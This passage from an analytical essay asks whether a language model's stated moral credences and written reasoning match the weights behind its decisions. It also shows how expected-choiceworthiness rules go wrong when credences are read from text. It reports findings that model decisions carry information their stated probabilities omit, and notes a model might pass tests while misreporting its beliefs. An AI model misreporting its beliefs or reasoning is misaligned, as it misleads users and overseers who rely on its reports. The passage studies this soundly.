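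Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, used a stricter test on medical diagnosis. If a stated probability contains everything the model knows about a patient's condition, then also learning the model's decision should not help predict the true diagnosis. In all 16 combinations of model and dataset, the decision did help. It reduced prediction error by an average of 15% for a Llama model and by 5% to 6% for the other three configurations, which used GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. So the models' decisions reflected information that their stated probabilities left out, though usually not much. The researchers add that passing such a test would show only that the stated belief could be the real one, since a sophisticated model might pass while misreporting its beliefs.

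These methods don't transfer easily to moral theories. Yamin and colleagues needed to know which patients were ill, and there is no equivalent data on whether deontology is true. Smolin and Wilder could compare beliefs across 500 cases per task because some patients are more likely to be ill than others, whereas a model's credence in deontology should be the same in every dilemma. Researchers could still calibrate moral text against decision weights by collecting a model's reasons and choices in many dilemmas and estimating how reliably each kind of statement reflects those weights. That would help predict verdicts, but it wouldn't measure the model's credences in moral theories.

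Another defence of the text is that it forms the model's view instead of reporting an existing one. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case without giving a number, then sampled several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in estimates for the same case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written, so the model's belief, in their sense, formed partly in the text. If moral weighing works the same way, it is a mistake to ask whether "the duty weighs more" matches an earlier credence, because the model did the weighing as it wrote.

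This defence applies only where the verdict depends on the weighing, and the experiments that replaced whole traces didn't rule out that models were following only the trace's conclusion. The defence also treats the credence as formed within one conversation, so the text is evidence mainly about that conversation. Smolin and Wilder found that estimates and decisions usually predicted each other better when both followed the same reasoning, though reasoning from another run still helped. By analogy, a user who reads a careful argument for the duty to the poorest may learn which considerations affected that answer, but much less about what the model would tell the next user.

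Finally, there may be no credences to report. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. If so, "the duty weighs more" doesn't report a credence, truly or falsely. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, take a different view of the underlying psychology, arguing that models meet key conditions that several philosophical theories set for having internal representations. Chalmers suggests avoiding the dispute by using broader notions that don't require a mind, on which even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal.

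A narrower version of this view is more persuasive. A model might represent facts about patients and respond reliably to promises, harm and fairness without any state that amounts to a degree of belief in deontology. It would still write credences if asked. *MET* (2026), which presents a method for moral reasoning in several languages, uses a prompt that lets the model select ways of handling moral uncertainty. One is to assign relative credibility to competing theories and choose the most probable answer, and another is to maximize expected value. Credences that a model states in response to such a prompt may not have existed before it.

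The evidence favours calibrating a model's written moral reasoning against the weights implied by its decisions, and treating that reasoning as part of the deliberation in conversations where tests show that it affects the verdict. Nothing so far justifies treating it as a measure of the model's credences in moral theories.

### Decision rules that take credences from text

Suppose a designer still feeds the percentages into a rule that maximizes expected choiceworthiness. In the lie example, the consequentialist shares of 52.6% and 61.5% are both below 2/3, so the rule recommends telling the truth. If the designer had used only dilemmas about age in which the models reasoned before deciding, the share would have been 68.2% and the rule would have recommended lying. And if the lie were worth −15 under deontology instead of −20, the threshold would be 60%, and the recommendation would depend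 on whether the models wrote their reasons before or after deciding.

Small errors in credence matter more when the stakes are higher. If the lie scored −1,000 under deontology, a 1% credence in deontology would be enough to forbid it, since 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1. At a credence of 0.5%, the lie would score almost +5. A model that mentions duties out of habit could easily produce an error larger than this half a percentage point.

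Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, raise a related problem for credences that researchers collect from people in simplified dilemmas. Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital. It can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin, which may save many diabetics if a military blockade continues. The robot has little time or computing power to predict how long the blockade will last. Szabo and Modgil argue that it should therefore give utilitarianism less weight when evaluating whether to save the insulin, even if at least half the population prefers that theory.

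Szabo and Modgil let the credences differ from one option to another, and prove that many decision rules, including expected choiceworthiness, can then rank an option below one that is worse on every theory. For example, suppose option A is worth 10 on utilitarianism and 2 on deontology, and option B is worth 9 and 1. If the credences in utilitarianism and deontology are 0.1 and 0.9 for A but 0.5 each for B, A's expected choiceworthiness is 2.8 and B's is 5. Szabo and Modgil don't think this is necessarily a defect, because the context may justify the different credences. But if the credences came from a model's separate paragraphs about A and B, the reversal might reflect only which theory happened to come up in each paragraph.

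The rule can go wrong even if the text is faithful. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in consequentialism and 0.3 in deontology, and uses the original values for the lie. Consequentialism contributes 7 in favour and deontology 6 against, so the model correctly recommends the lie. Its text gives the two theories the same prominence they had in the decision, 7/13 and 6/13, or about 54% and 46%. A designer who takes these figures for credences calculates 0.54 × 10 − 0.46 × 20 = −3.8, so the rule recommends telling the truth. This happens because the weights in the text already include the stakes, and the rule multiplies by them again.
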